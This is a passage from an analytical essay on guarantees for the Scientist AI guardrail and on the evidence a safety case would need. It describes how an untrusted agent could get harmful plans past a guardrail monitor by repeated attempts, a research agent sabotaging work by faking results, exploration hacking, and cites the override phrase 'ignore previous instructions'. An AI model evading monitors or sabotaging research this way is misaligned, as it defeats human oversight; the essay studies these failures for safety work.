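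Requirement 5.23 specifies only that the constant be finite, and a suitable constant always exists when there are finitely many bands. One choice of $C_{\text{bad}}$ is one over the smallest nonzero share of dangerous Predictors in any band at initialization. With this choice, the requirement holds for every training method, even one designed to produce dangerous Predictors, because no share can exceed 100%. But $C_{\text{bad}}R_{\text{shell}}$ is then at least one, so the bound doesn't rule anything out.

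The theorem is therefore useful to a developer only if $C_{\text{bad}}$ is known to be small. Suppose $R_{\text{shell}}$ is $10^{-8}$ and 1% of training runs end in a dangerous Predictor. This is consistent with the theorem and implies only that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is at least $10^6$. To guarantee that the chance of a dangerous Predictor is below one in 1,000 with the same $R_{\text{shell}}$, the developer would need to know that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is below $10^5$.

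Bengio's team calls the theorem "algebraic" once Requirement 5.23 is granted, and acknowledges that nobody can directly compute either constant in practice. The theorem has the form of a non-asymptotic bound, but for now its constants are as unknown as those in universal learning rates, so support for it has to come from the arguments that both constants are small.

### Are dangerous predictors rare?

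In an earlier talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that Predictors with goals of their own are unlikely to arise by accident because they fill an exponentially small part of the space of all Predictors. Rarity isn't enough by itself, because accurate Predictors are exponentially rare too, and training routinely finds them. For example, random answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions have a probability of about $10^{-161}$ of being at least 90% correct. The 2026 paper improves on the argument by comparing Predictors with similar losses and by separately addressing what training selects for.

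Its argument for a small $R_{\text{shell}}$ is that serious harm usually takes many errors that fit together. In the paper's illustration, the guardrail protects users of a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 healthy users severely, the chatbot would have to influence each one gradually, and the guardrail would have to wrongly approve about 100 critical messages per user. If 1% of the Predictors in a band make any given one of these errors, and the errors are independent, then the share that makes all 10,000 is

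$$(10^{-2})^{10{,}000}=10^{-20{,}000}.$$

This figure depends almost entirely on the assumption that errors are independent. Suppose instead that Predictors differ in how error-prone they are, with error rates that follow a beta distribution and still average 1%, and that any two errors have a correlation of 0.09. The share then rises to about $10^{-35}$. If a single misreading, such as treating growing emotional dependence as a sign of trust, causes all the errors, then each Predictor makes either all 10,000 errors or none, and the share is $10^{-2}$.

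A neural network's errors seem likely to share causes. The network uses the same weights to judge every message, and the critical messages resemble one another because the chatbot uses the same kind of influence on each user. Scientist AI is also designed to explain many observations with a few common facts and mechanisms. That should make it more accurate, but an error about one mechanism would affect every prediction that relies on it, so its errors could be correlated even without a hidden goal.

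The paper states that the theorem does not assume independence and that the 1% is only illustrative, since $R_{\text{shell}}$ is by definition the actual share of Predictors with the whole pattern. The figure of $10^{-20{,}000}$ is therefore not a mistake in the theorem, but it is also not evidence that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small.

Bengio's team has two further replies to the idea of a shared misreading. The first is that an error affecting many outputs would raise the loss and so put the Predictor in a different band. However, $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the maximum over all bands, so dangerous Predictors must be rare in that band too. The loss may also hardly rise if the affected queries are a small part of training. The second reply is that a misreading would conflict with paraphrases, entailments and contradictions elsewhere in the data, and the loss penalizes such conflicts. This penalty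 probably removes many misreadings, but not one that the network applies consistently to every paraphrase.

The argument also covers only harms that need coordination. The paper excludes harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes due to limited data or compute. If $H$ is a death from a wrong answer about a drug dose, one error may be enough to cause it. The theorem remains true for such cases because the definition of a dangerous Predictor still includes them, but there is then no reason to expect $R_{\text{shell}}$ to be small.

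### Training without a signal about consequences

The case for a small $C_{\text{bad}}$ depends on what the paper calls consequence-invariance, the rule that training must exclude any signal about the consequences of deploying an answer. The rule forbids both reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes and choosing between saved versions by how well they did in deployment. The Predictor may still learn to forecast consequences. Bengio's team argues that without a signal towards harm, nothing in training would favor the few Predictors that would cause it.

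The formal version uses symmetries called consequence shuffles. A consequence shuffle $\sigma$ rearranges possible futures but leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if $Q(y\mid x)=Q(\sigma y\mid\sigma x)$ for every such shuffle, and the paper proves that the exact posterior has this property. Training is consequence-invariant if shuffling the Predictor before an update gives the same result as shuffling it afterwards.

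In one of the paper's examples, a number goes up or down by one at each step. A published forecast influences the move, so any forecast between 1/4 and 3/4 is self-fulfilling. A Predictor could use this to steer the number. Swapping up and down is a consequence shuffle here, so if an invariant Predictor favours upward moves at $-3$, it must favour downward moves equally at $3$, and it can't favour either at zero. It therefore can't steer the number towards 5 from both sides, but it can still steer it towards zero, because swapping up and down leaves that policy unchanged.

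The protection covers only futures that the prior treats as interchangeable. Most hazards have no interchangeable harmless counterpart. Swapping "this compound is toxic" with "this compound is harmless" would contradict the chemistry that makes it toxic, so no shuffle exchanges the two, and the condition does not limit errors about toxicity. The paper acknowledges that invariance gives no protection where the past determines the answer.

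The requirement is also hard to verify. According to the paper, it holds automatically if training gives each safety query and its shuffled version equal weight. That seems right for the loss but not for the updates, because a network may learn one of two mirror-image statements faster due to how its weights represent the words.

Even perfectly neutral training can select strongly among predictors in the same loss band. Suppose a Predictor answers 100 common questions and one rare question about a hazard. The loss is a weighted sum of squared errors, with the rare question weighted 1/100 as much as each common one. All errors start as independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and gradient descent with small steps shrinks each error at a rate proportional to its weight. By the time the common errors have shrunk by a factor of 22,000, the error on the hazard has shrunk by less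 than 10%.

A Predictor is dangerous here if it underestimates the hazard by at least 0.5 and this one error accounts for at least 90% of its loss, so that it is accurate about nearly everything else. Training produces a dangerous Predictor in about 29% of runs. At initialization, the share is below $10^{-51}$ in every loss band, because a random Predictor with a low loss almost always has its remaining error spread over many questions. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is therefore above $10^{50}$, even though training never used any information about consequences and simply learned the common questions first.

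Giving the hazard the same weight as the other questions would solve the problem in this example by reducing $C_{\text{bad}}$ to one. The paper requires a minimum weight for safety queries, but this applies only to their total, so any particular hazard can still have very little weight, especially one that the developers haven't thought of.

### The refined bound

Appendix B of the paper replaces the two constants with a bound for each loss band:

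$$\nu_t(\mathcal A\mid B)\le\exp\big[K_B(t)+K_B^{\mu}+\ln N_H(B)-d_B\Psi_B\big].$$

Here $d_B$ is roughly the number of independent ways Predictors in the band can differ, and $\Psi_B$ measures how quickly danger becomes rare as that number grows. $N_H(B)$ counts the patterns of error that could lead to the harm. $K_B^{\mu}$ corrects for an initialization that is not evenly spread over the band, and $K_B(t)$ corrects for whatever training adds by favouring visible features, such as gradient size, that happen to correlate with danger. This bound is tighter than Theorem 5.26 because it doesn't combine the worst rarity in one band with the worst enrichment in another.

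In the simplest case, errors are equally likely to point in any direction. Suppose there are a million directions, 10,000 of them matter for the harm, and a Predictor is dangerous if those 10,000 contain at least 2% of its total squared error, compared with an average of 1%. The paper's formula then gives an upper bound of about $10^{-850}$ on the share of Predictors that are dangerous, for one pattern of harm. But if those directions typically contain 3% of a network's squared error, a dangerous Predictor is the normal case. The paper also warns that its exponent can collapse if harmful errors lie along flat directions, in which a Predictor can change a lot without much effect on the loss.

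Bengio's team expects $K_B(t)$ to grow with the number of errors that the harm requires, not with the much larger $d_B$. The 101-question example is a counterexample, because the harm requires only one error but $K_B(t)$ is above 115. With 1,000 common questions, it would be above 1,100. Each common question that the network masters makes the trained Predictors less like random ones with the same loss. The correction can therefore grow as fast as the term that is supposed to outweigh it. This need not happen in a real system, but the absence of a signal about consequences is not enough to prevent it.

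A smaller problem is that the paper's guardrail would still release answers if the network started with log-odds near zero. The paper suggests that this initialization makes missed hazards less likely, because the network then gives every harm a probability near 1/2. But the guardrail limits only the rise in log-odds from releasing an answer, which is zero if the probability is 1/2 with or without a release. The initialization would make missed hazards less likely if the guardrail limited the probability itself.

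### Tests that could refute the argument

The paper proposes a way to test the claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small. Developers would initialize and train many Predictors independently, sort them into narrow loss bands, and search for dangerous ones, especially in the bands where training spends most of its time. The claim would be refuted if they found many dangerous Predictors in one band, but the paper says that a search that finds none would not confirm it. Certification therefore needs a structural argument or a reliable way to sample from a band.

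Sampling is difficult because randomly initialized networks almost never have a low loss. The paper mentions stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics as a possible probe, but that method has no general convergence guarantee for neural networks. If a search among trained networks finds that many are dangerous, the cause may be a large $R_{\text{shell}}$ or a large $C_{\text{bad}}$, and the search can't distinguish between them. The distinction hardly matters for a deployment decision, since either would be reason enough to stop.

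The paper's test for $K_B(t)$ is probably more practical. Developers would compare networks with nearly equal losses and check whether gradients, remaining errors or the state of the optimizer predict which ones are dangerous. A strong predictor would indicate that training can favour dangerous networks by accident. In the example with 101 questions, developers could identify the dangerous networks immediately from their remaining errors.

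Both tests require someone to decide which networks are dangerous, and the definition uses the exact posterior's probability of harm. Testers would have to use a proxy instead, such as known hazards that they deliberately make rare in the training data. They could then measure how often trained networks underestimate those hazards, but they would have to argue separately that unknown hazards behave the same way.

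## The evidence a safety case would need

A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that the UK nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and that the car industry and healthcare have since adopted it. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks. A safety case for a predictor trained towards a Bayesian posterior would need more than the claim that training converges. It would have to state how large the remaining error is and which questions it affects, with evidence for both.

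### Convergence as a claim that needs evidence

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, is a good model for such a case. It sets out an argument that a developer could one day make and marks where evidence is missing. The argument concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by faking results. In training, two AI debaters argue over an answer, a simulated human judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winner. The aim is a game in which honesty is the best strategy for both debaters at equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its policy.

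The argument has four main claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At any such equilibrium, the system is wrong in at most a fraction $r_0$ of cases.
3. In deployment, the error rate stays below a slightly higher limit $r$, because training continues.
4. A system with error rate $r$ cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

Buhl and colleagues split the first claim into parts and ask what evidence supports each one. A proof should establish that efficient equilibrium players exist. If more training brings little improvement and the answers look roughly reasonable, training has probably converged. Showing that it has converged to the global equilibrium is much harder. They cite a theorem that equilibria are quick to compute in a related type of game where a table can list every strategy, but debate is not such a game. They have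 no good evidence that gradient descent won't stop at a local optimum. They suspect that the main danger is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying strategies that training would then reinforce, but they give no evidence for this.

One proposed test is to train one debater further while the other stays fixed. If the fixed debater's reward barely falls, it was probably not holding back. A developer could similarly test a predictor by training a copy further on safety questions alone and measuring how much its answers change. Large changes would show that the original had not converged. Small changes could mean that it had, or that both networks were stuck at the same suboptimal solution.

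Buhl and colleagues call this kind of argument an "asymptotic guarantee", but unlike a limit result, it includes a finite error rate and a reason why the setting can tolerate that rate. They conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques.

To connect the error rate to harm, a developer would estimate how many bad actions sabotage requires. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, 0.1% of its actions across all runs are bad, and sabotage requires at least ten bad actions in the same run. If errors are independent, the chance of that is about one in ten million per run. If they cluster, it can be as high as 10%, because one run in ten could contain ten bad actions and the others none. The safety case therefore needs evidence about how errors cluster as well as a low average error rate. In the sketch, the developer also resets the agent's data centre after each run so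 that bad actions cannot build up across runs.

A case for Scientist AI would need similar claims:

| Debate sketch | Predictor trained towards a posterior |
|---|---|
| Training is near the global equilibrium | The network is near the exact posterior |
| Answers at equilibrium are mostly right | A guardrail running on the exact posterior is adequate |
| Continued training keeps the error rate low | The network stays accurate on the queries that deployment produces |
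| The setting tolerates the remaining errors | The setting tolerates the remaining wrong releases |

The third and fourth rows are harder for Scientist AI. The debate sketch covers only low-stakes settings, where a few bad decisions can't do much damage, and relies on retraining the system on its deployment tasks. But a guardrail may have to prevent harm that a single wrong release could cause. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* also rules out any loop in which the Predictor's released answers generate its own training updates. Observations from deployment can be used only in the data set for a later training run.

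Neither Buhl and colleagues nor Bengio's team report that a developer has filed a safety case based on convergence to a posterior. Buhl and colleagues described their safety case sketch as the first to use theory about training, rather than test results, as its central evidence.

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering, criticize AI safety cases that treat a finished model as safe because its developer can't find anything wrong with it. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, with testing as only one step. The argument for Scientist AI does fairly well by this standard, because it starts with how developers record data and what the loss rewards. Its main weakness is the lack of measurements on a trained system.

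### From a guardrail to a tolerated error

Suppose a network $Q$ trains by log loss on yes-or-no queries whose answers come from the exact posterior $P_n$, and let $\varepsilon$ be its average excess loss in nats. This excess is the average KL divergence from $P_n$ to $Q$. For a yes-or-no query, the total variation distance is simply the difference between the two probabilities, so Pinsker's inequality, which bounds that distance using the KL divergence, gives

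$$2\,\mathbb E\big[(P_n-Q)^2\big]\le\varepsilon .$$

By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative exceeds a given level in at most a share of cases equal to its average divided by that level. Therefore

$$\Pr\big(|P_n-Q|>\delta\big)\le\frac{\varepsilon}{2\delta^2}.$$

With $\varepsilon=10^{-4}$ nats and $\delta=0.05$, up to 2% of queries can be wrong by more than 0.05. To guarantee that at most one query in a million is that wrong, the developer needs $\varepsilon=5\times10^{-9}$ nats. The bound is nearly exact when the right answer is close to 0.5. For example, a network that answers 0.55 instead of 0.5 on 2% of queries, and is perfect on the rest, has an average excess loss of about $1.005\times10^{-4}$ nats.

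The tolerable share depends on how many queries the system will answer. If it answers a million queries and a single error could cause the harm, a share of one in a million allows one error on average. Keeping the chance of any such error below 1% requires a share of $10^{-8}$, and therefore an excess loss of at most $5\times10^{-11}$ nats.

Whether this is achievable depends heavily on how fast training converges. The excess must fall from $10^{-4}$ to $5\times10^{-9}$, a factor of 20,000. If it shrinks with the inverse square root of the number of steps, as one term does in the GFlowNet bound of Hu and colleagues, this takes 400 million times as many steps. If it shrinks exponentially, say by a factor of $e$ each day, it takes about ten more days. The bound is only an upper limit, so training may be faster than it guarantees, but a developer who relies on a faster rate needs evidence for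 it.

### A serious risk that barely changes the loss

An error of 0.05 is also a poor standard for rare harms. Suppose the posterior gives a 1% chance that releasing an answer causes serious harm, and the network reports 0.01%. The two probabilities differ by less than 0.01, so this query does not even count as an error in the calculation above. The excess loss on it is

$$0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.0001}+0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.9999}\approx0.036\text{ nats}.$$

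If this happens on one query in a million, it adds $3.6\times10^{-8}$ nats to the average loss. An error of 0.00013 on every question whose correct answer is 50% would add the same amount. The average loss therefore can't show whether a model is slightly imprecise everywhere or underestimates one serious risk a hundredfold.

The rarer the harm, the less the loss changes when the network underestimates it a hundredfold:

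| Posterior risk | Reported risk | Excess loss on the query (nats) | Average if it affects one query in a million (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5% | 2.0 | $2.0\times10^{-6}$ |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.036 | $3.6\times10^{-8}$ |
| 0.01% | 0.0001% | 0.00036 | $3.6\times10^{-10}$ |

If the posterior risk on a query is at least $p$ and the network underestimates it by a factor of at least $k$, the excess loss on that query is at least $p(\ln k-1+1/k)$. The share of queries with such an error is therefore at most $\varepsilon$ divided by this amount. With $\varepsilon=10^{-4}$, the network could underestimate a risk of 1% or more by a factor of at least 100 on up to about 0.28% of queries. With $\varepsilon=3.6\times10^{-8}$, it could do so on at most one query in a million.

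The guardrail in Scientist AI compares log-odds, so a hundredfold underestimate can hide the whole rise in risk and cause the guardrail to release the answer. Smaller errors matter only when the exact rise is close to the threshold, but they are even harder to detect. Underestimating a risk of one in 10,000 by 0.1 in log-odds adds about $5\times10^{-7}$ nats to the expected log loss on that query.

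### What a developer can see of the excess loss

Training software reports the average loss, which is the excess plus the entropy of the posterior's answers. Nobody knows this entropy for questions about the real world. A measured loss of 0.3 nats could therefore come from a perfect network answering uncertain questions or a poor network answering fairly predictable ones. A loss that has stopped falling doesn't show that the excess is zero, since the excess may have levelled off above zero.

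Comparing two networks on the same queries avoids this problem because the entropy cancels. If one network's true average loss is 0.0003 nats lower, the other's excess loss must be at least 0.0003 nats. The comparison can therefore show that the worse network has not converged, but not that the better one has, because both may be missing the same hazard.

Even if the developer knew the entropy exactly, sampling noise would be a serious obstacle. If the loss on single queries has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, estimating the average to within a standard error of $10^{-4}$ nats takes 25 million queries. Reducing the standard error to $5\times10^{-9}$ nats takes $10^{16}$ queries, or about 300 years at a million queries per second.

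Some losses, such as trajectory balance for GFlowNets, have a known minimum of zero. If a developer can calculate such a loss, its value shows how far it is above the minimum. This is an advantage over log loss, but converting the value into a distance from the posterior takes further information, such as the coverage ratio for GFlowNets. Some objectives, such as the average KL divergence from $P_n$, are zero at the posterior but impossible to calculate.

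### A minimum weight for safety queries

A natural response to the hidden-harm example is to train on the important queries more often. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* does this in Requirement 5.17, which reserves at least a share $\tau$ of training for safety queries, the guardrail's questions about harm. If the average excess loss over all queries is $\varepsilon$, the average over safety queries is then at most $\varepsilon/\tau$.

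Suppose that, without this rule, one training query in 1,000 is a safety query, and one safety query in 1,000 concerns the hidden 1% risk, so one training query in a million concerns that risk. Raising the share of safety queries to 10% makes queries about the risk 100 times more common, and the underestimate then adds $3.6\times10^{-6}$ nats to the average instead of $3.6\times10^{-8}$. As a result, the training pressure to correct the underestimate is stronger, and a test that samples training queries is 100 times more likely to include one about the risk.

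This is probably the best remedy available for hazards that developers can name, and they can give each one its own minimum weight. But the paper's requirement applies only to the total weight. If a million distinct hazards share 10% of training equally, each gets one query in ten million, and an excess of $3.6\times10^{-9}$ nats is enough to hide a 1% risk for one of them.

Deciding what counts as a safety query is also difficult. The requirement covers every guardrail query about a release that could change the probability of the harm. A question about the boiling point of a solvent could qualify if the answer helps someone make a poison. To list all such queries, the developer would need to know every route to the harm, which is much of what the Predictor is supposed to work out. The developer could avoid needing a list by having the guardrail ask about harm for every possible release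 and including all of those questions in training, but the dangerous cases would then be rare again among harmless ones.

### When the queries change

The calculations so far use the training distribution. If no query is more than $s$ times as common in deployment as in training, the average excess loss in deployment is at most $s\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=5\times10^{-9}$ and $s=1{,}000$, the upper bound on the share of queries wrong by more than 0.05 rises from one in a million to one in 1,000. If deployment produces a query that training could never have produced, no finite $s$ satisfies the condition, so the guarantee no longer holds.

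Bengio's team reasonably replies that the posterior defines a right answer for every query in advance, however unusual, so deployment changes only which queries arise. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* says the usual problem of generalizing from training to deployment becomes one of optimization. Developers can generate training examples of a new type of query without waiting for new observations of the world, but only if they expect that type. Having a correct target for a query also does not make the network's answer accurate.

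Deployment can also push queries towards the network's mistakes. If the system withholds an answer, users may rephrase the question until they get one. If the guardrail wrongly passes each new wording of a dangerous question with an independent probability of 2%, a user who tries 50 wordings has a 64% chance of getting an answer.

### Agents that search for errors

The same selection can happen automatically when the guardrail checks an AI agent's plans. Scientist AI's design allows this, because the code around the Predictor may take proposals from an untrusted agent. Suppose an agent draws up 1,000 plans, and the 50 that score highest on its goal are harmful. The guardrail approves every harmless plan and has a 2% chance of wrongly approving each harmful one, independently of the others. If the agent picks the highest-scoring plan that passes, its choice is harmful 64% of the time. A plan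 picked at random would be both harmful and approved only 0.1% of the time. The agent doesn't need to know anything about the guardrail or intend to deceive it.

An agent that intends to deceive the guardrail can keep trying. If one harmful proposal in a million gets through, a million independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. Limiting the agent to 100 attempts reduces this to about 0.01%, provided the attempts are no better than random guesses. An agent that learns from rejections, or can run its own copy of the guardrail, may need far fewer attempts. The safety case therefore has to specify what the agent can see and how often it can try.

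*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* leaves adversarial queries out of scope, but suggests that the way the system records text should give some protection. If a document contains the words "ignore previous instructions", the Predictor treats them as something a person wrote rather than as an instruction. This should help against hidden commands, but not when an agent makes an ordinary proposal whose risk the Predictor underestimates.

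Buhl and colleagues have a similar problem. They don't know where their reward signal fails, so they treat every remaining error as if a fully competent adversary had chosen it. The setting is then safe only if that adversary can't do serious damage with the few errors available. A guardrail developer could make the same assumption, but it would rule out deployments in which one wrong approval leads to catastrophe.

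### How many tests are enough

If a system fails each test independently with probability $f$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ tests is $(1-f)^n$. This drops to 5% when $f$ is about $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. So $n$ tests without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below roughly $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. If one test fails, the total needed for the same conclusion rises to about 4.7 million.

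The rule assumes that the developer chose the network before testing it. If the developer tests each of 100 saved versions and deploys one that passes, the $3$ must become about $7.6$ to keep the same overall confidence. The test count must restart after a new training run, because that produces a new network. It must also restart after the developer fixes a failure, because the old tests are no longer a random sample for the corrected network.

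*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) shows that even simple control tasks can require too many simulations to establish a high probability of safety. A shield checks each action of a learning agent before the agent carries it out. The shield uses a trusted backup controller instead if, after the action, the backup might be unable to return the system to safety. One way to check this is to simulate many random futures. Establishing a safety probability of 0.9999 for one action with 99% confidence would take about 46,000 simulations without a failure. Goodall and Belardinelli couldn't run that many in a reasonable time and tried at most 5,000, which supports only about 0.999. (The paper also gives 46,000 for a tolerance of 0.00001, but its formula then requires about 460,000.) In a task that involved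 balancing a pole on a cart, running 5,000 simulations that looked 100 steps ahead took nearly two minutes for each action.

Their own shield avoids this limit by calculating the spread of possible futures instead of sampling them. This took 6.5 seconds in the same test, and a stricter tolerance needs no extra computation. By the end of training, the shielded agents had a measured safety probability of 1.000 on all ten tasks. But the shield's guarantee depends on other assumptions, including that the futures are close to normally distributed. On one task with an obstacle, the simulated futures failed a test of normality at 13 of 21 steps. Goodall and Belardinelli regard the departures as mostly negligible, but small departures can matter a lot for events as rare as one in 10,000.

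Guarantees for single actions also weaken over a long run. In a simulated hopping robot, a tolerance of 0.0001 per step gave a guarantee of only 0.90 over 1,000 steps.

With enough known structure, a finite sample can support a guarantee for all future time. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, study systems with known equations of motion and random disturbances of unknown distribution. They first use the equations to find a safe region that no possible disturbance can push the system out of. Then they use independent samples of the disturbances to bound the chance that the system fails to reach this region safely within a fixed number of steps. Once the system is in the region, the equations guarantee that it stays safe forever, so the samples have to cover only a finite period. A Predictor that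 answers questions about the whole world has no such equations, and nobody has identified a set of network states or queries that could serve as the safe region.

Real outcomes provide a slower test of a guardrail. Suppose it estimates the risk of harm at 0.01% for a type of release whose true risk is 1%. After 300 such releases, there is a 95% chance that at least one has caused harm. A developer can learn from this if the harm is mild, but if it is severe, the evidence comes too late.

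### Evidence for each premise

A case that rests on convergence would need evidence of several types, since each supports a different premise:

| Premise | Evidence | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| The loss is smallest only at the posterior | A proof, and a check that the software uses the same loss | That training gets near the minimum |
| Training approaches the posterior | Reference problems with computable posteriors | Accuracy on problems too large to solve exactly |
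| More training would bring it closer | Error trends with compute | That the trend continues |
| It is accurate on deployment queries | Measured coverage | Accuracy on hazards that nobody has listed |
| The remaining error fits inside the margins | Two-sided error bounds | Anything about queries for which no bounds exist |
| The guardrail stops harmful releases | Adversarial search | That a better search would also fail |
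| Withholding is a safe response to doubt | Tested abstention | That the network has doubts when it should |

Reference problems avoid most of the measurement difficulties above. A developer can build artificial worlds small enough for a computer to sum over every causal model, and plant hazards in them at known rates. Comparing the network's answer with the exact posterior then gives the KL divergence for each query directly, with no unknown entropy and no noise from random outcomes. Three million tests are also practical if each takes a few milliseconds. Hülskamp and colleagues made such a comparison for prior-data fitted networks, and it revealed errors in rare settings that an average could have hidden. The largest weakness of this evidence is the gap between artificial worlds and the real one. A developer can narrow it by testing on increasingly complex worlds, but even the most complex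 one will be much simpler than the world the system operates in.

Measuring how the error falls as compute grows would help with that gap, but the trend can be misleading. Suppose the excess loss is $0.1/\sqrt{C}+10^{-5}$ nats, where $C$ is the amount of compute in some unit. At $C=1$, 100 and 10,000 it is 0.10001, 0.01001 and 0.00101, which looks like a simple power law. Extrapolating to $C=10^{10}$ gives $10^{-6}$, but the true value is 11 times that. The constant term could come from a limit on what the network can represent, which extra training would not remove. To detect it, the developer needs to measure errors close to those the safety case relies on.

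A developer can easily measure coverage of listed hazards by counting how often each appears in training and testing the network's accuracy on it. For types of query that are not on any list, the Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next query is of an unseen type by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the number of queries so far. If 200 types have appeared exactly once among a million deployment queries, roughly one query in 5,000 will be of a new type. The estimate depends on how the developer sorts queries into types, and it assumes that future queries come from the same source. It also doesn't measure how dangerous the new types are.

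Upper and lower bounds on the posterior probability for each query would most directly support the margins that Bengio's team wants to use. An error bound of $\delta$ that holds only for most queries doesn't guarantee anything about the query at hand. For rare harms, the upper and lower bounds have to be very tight. Suppose the network assigns harm a probability of 0.0001 with or without a release, and the developer knows only that each figure is accurate to within 0.05. The true risk could be about 0.05 with the release and as low as the guardrail's floor without it. With a floor of one in a million, the release could raise the log-odds of harm by nearly 11, so a cautious guardrail would withhold almost everything. If each figure were accurate to within 10% of its value, the rise could be at most about 0.2.

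Methods such as bidirectional Monte Carlo provide two-sided bounds, but they require a formula for the prior times the likelihood and usually simulated data. For questions in ordinary language, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* suggests as future work a separate estimator of the error in the Predictor's risk estimates, so that the threshold can adapt. That estimator would also need evidence that it is accurate, because it could easily miss the same hazards as the Predictor.

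An adversarial search can quickly prove that a guardrail is inadequate. A search that finds nothing is informative only if the developer knows how good the search is. One way to measure this is to plant errors, for example by training a copy of the network to underestimate 100 hazards, and then have a team that doesn't know the list look for them. If the team finds 90, it would probably also have found most natural errors of a similar type, but if it finds five, its failure to find natural errors is only weak evidence that there are none. Natural errors may also be harder to find than planted ones. A future agent may search better than any team available now, so the developer should repeat the test as agents improve.

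Tests of abstention have to measure how often the system withholds harmless answers as well as dangerous ones. The hopping robot that Goodall and Belardinelli tested had a perfect safety record, but the shield overrode the learning agent at every step, so the safety came entirely from the backup controller. A guardrail that withholds everything would also satisfy the limit on added risk, since that limit compares the system with one that never answers.

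The comparison assumes that withholding is the safe option. If a doctor asks about an overdose and gets no answer, the patient may die, and a guardrail that counts only the extra risk from answering would miss that harm. Developers therefore need to test what people and other systems do when the Predictor gives no answer. They also can't rely on abstention to catch every error. In the hidden-harm example, the network reports a risk of 0.01% with high confidence, and nothing in that answer would cause the system to withhold it.
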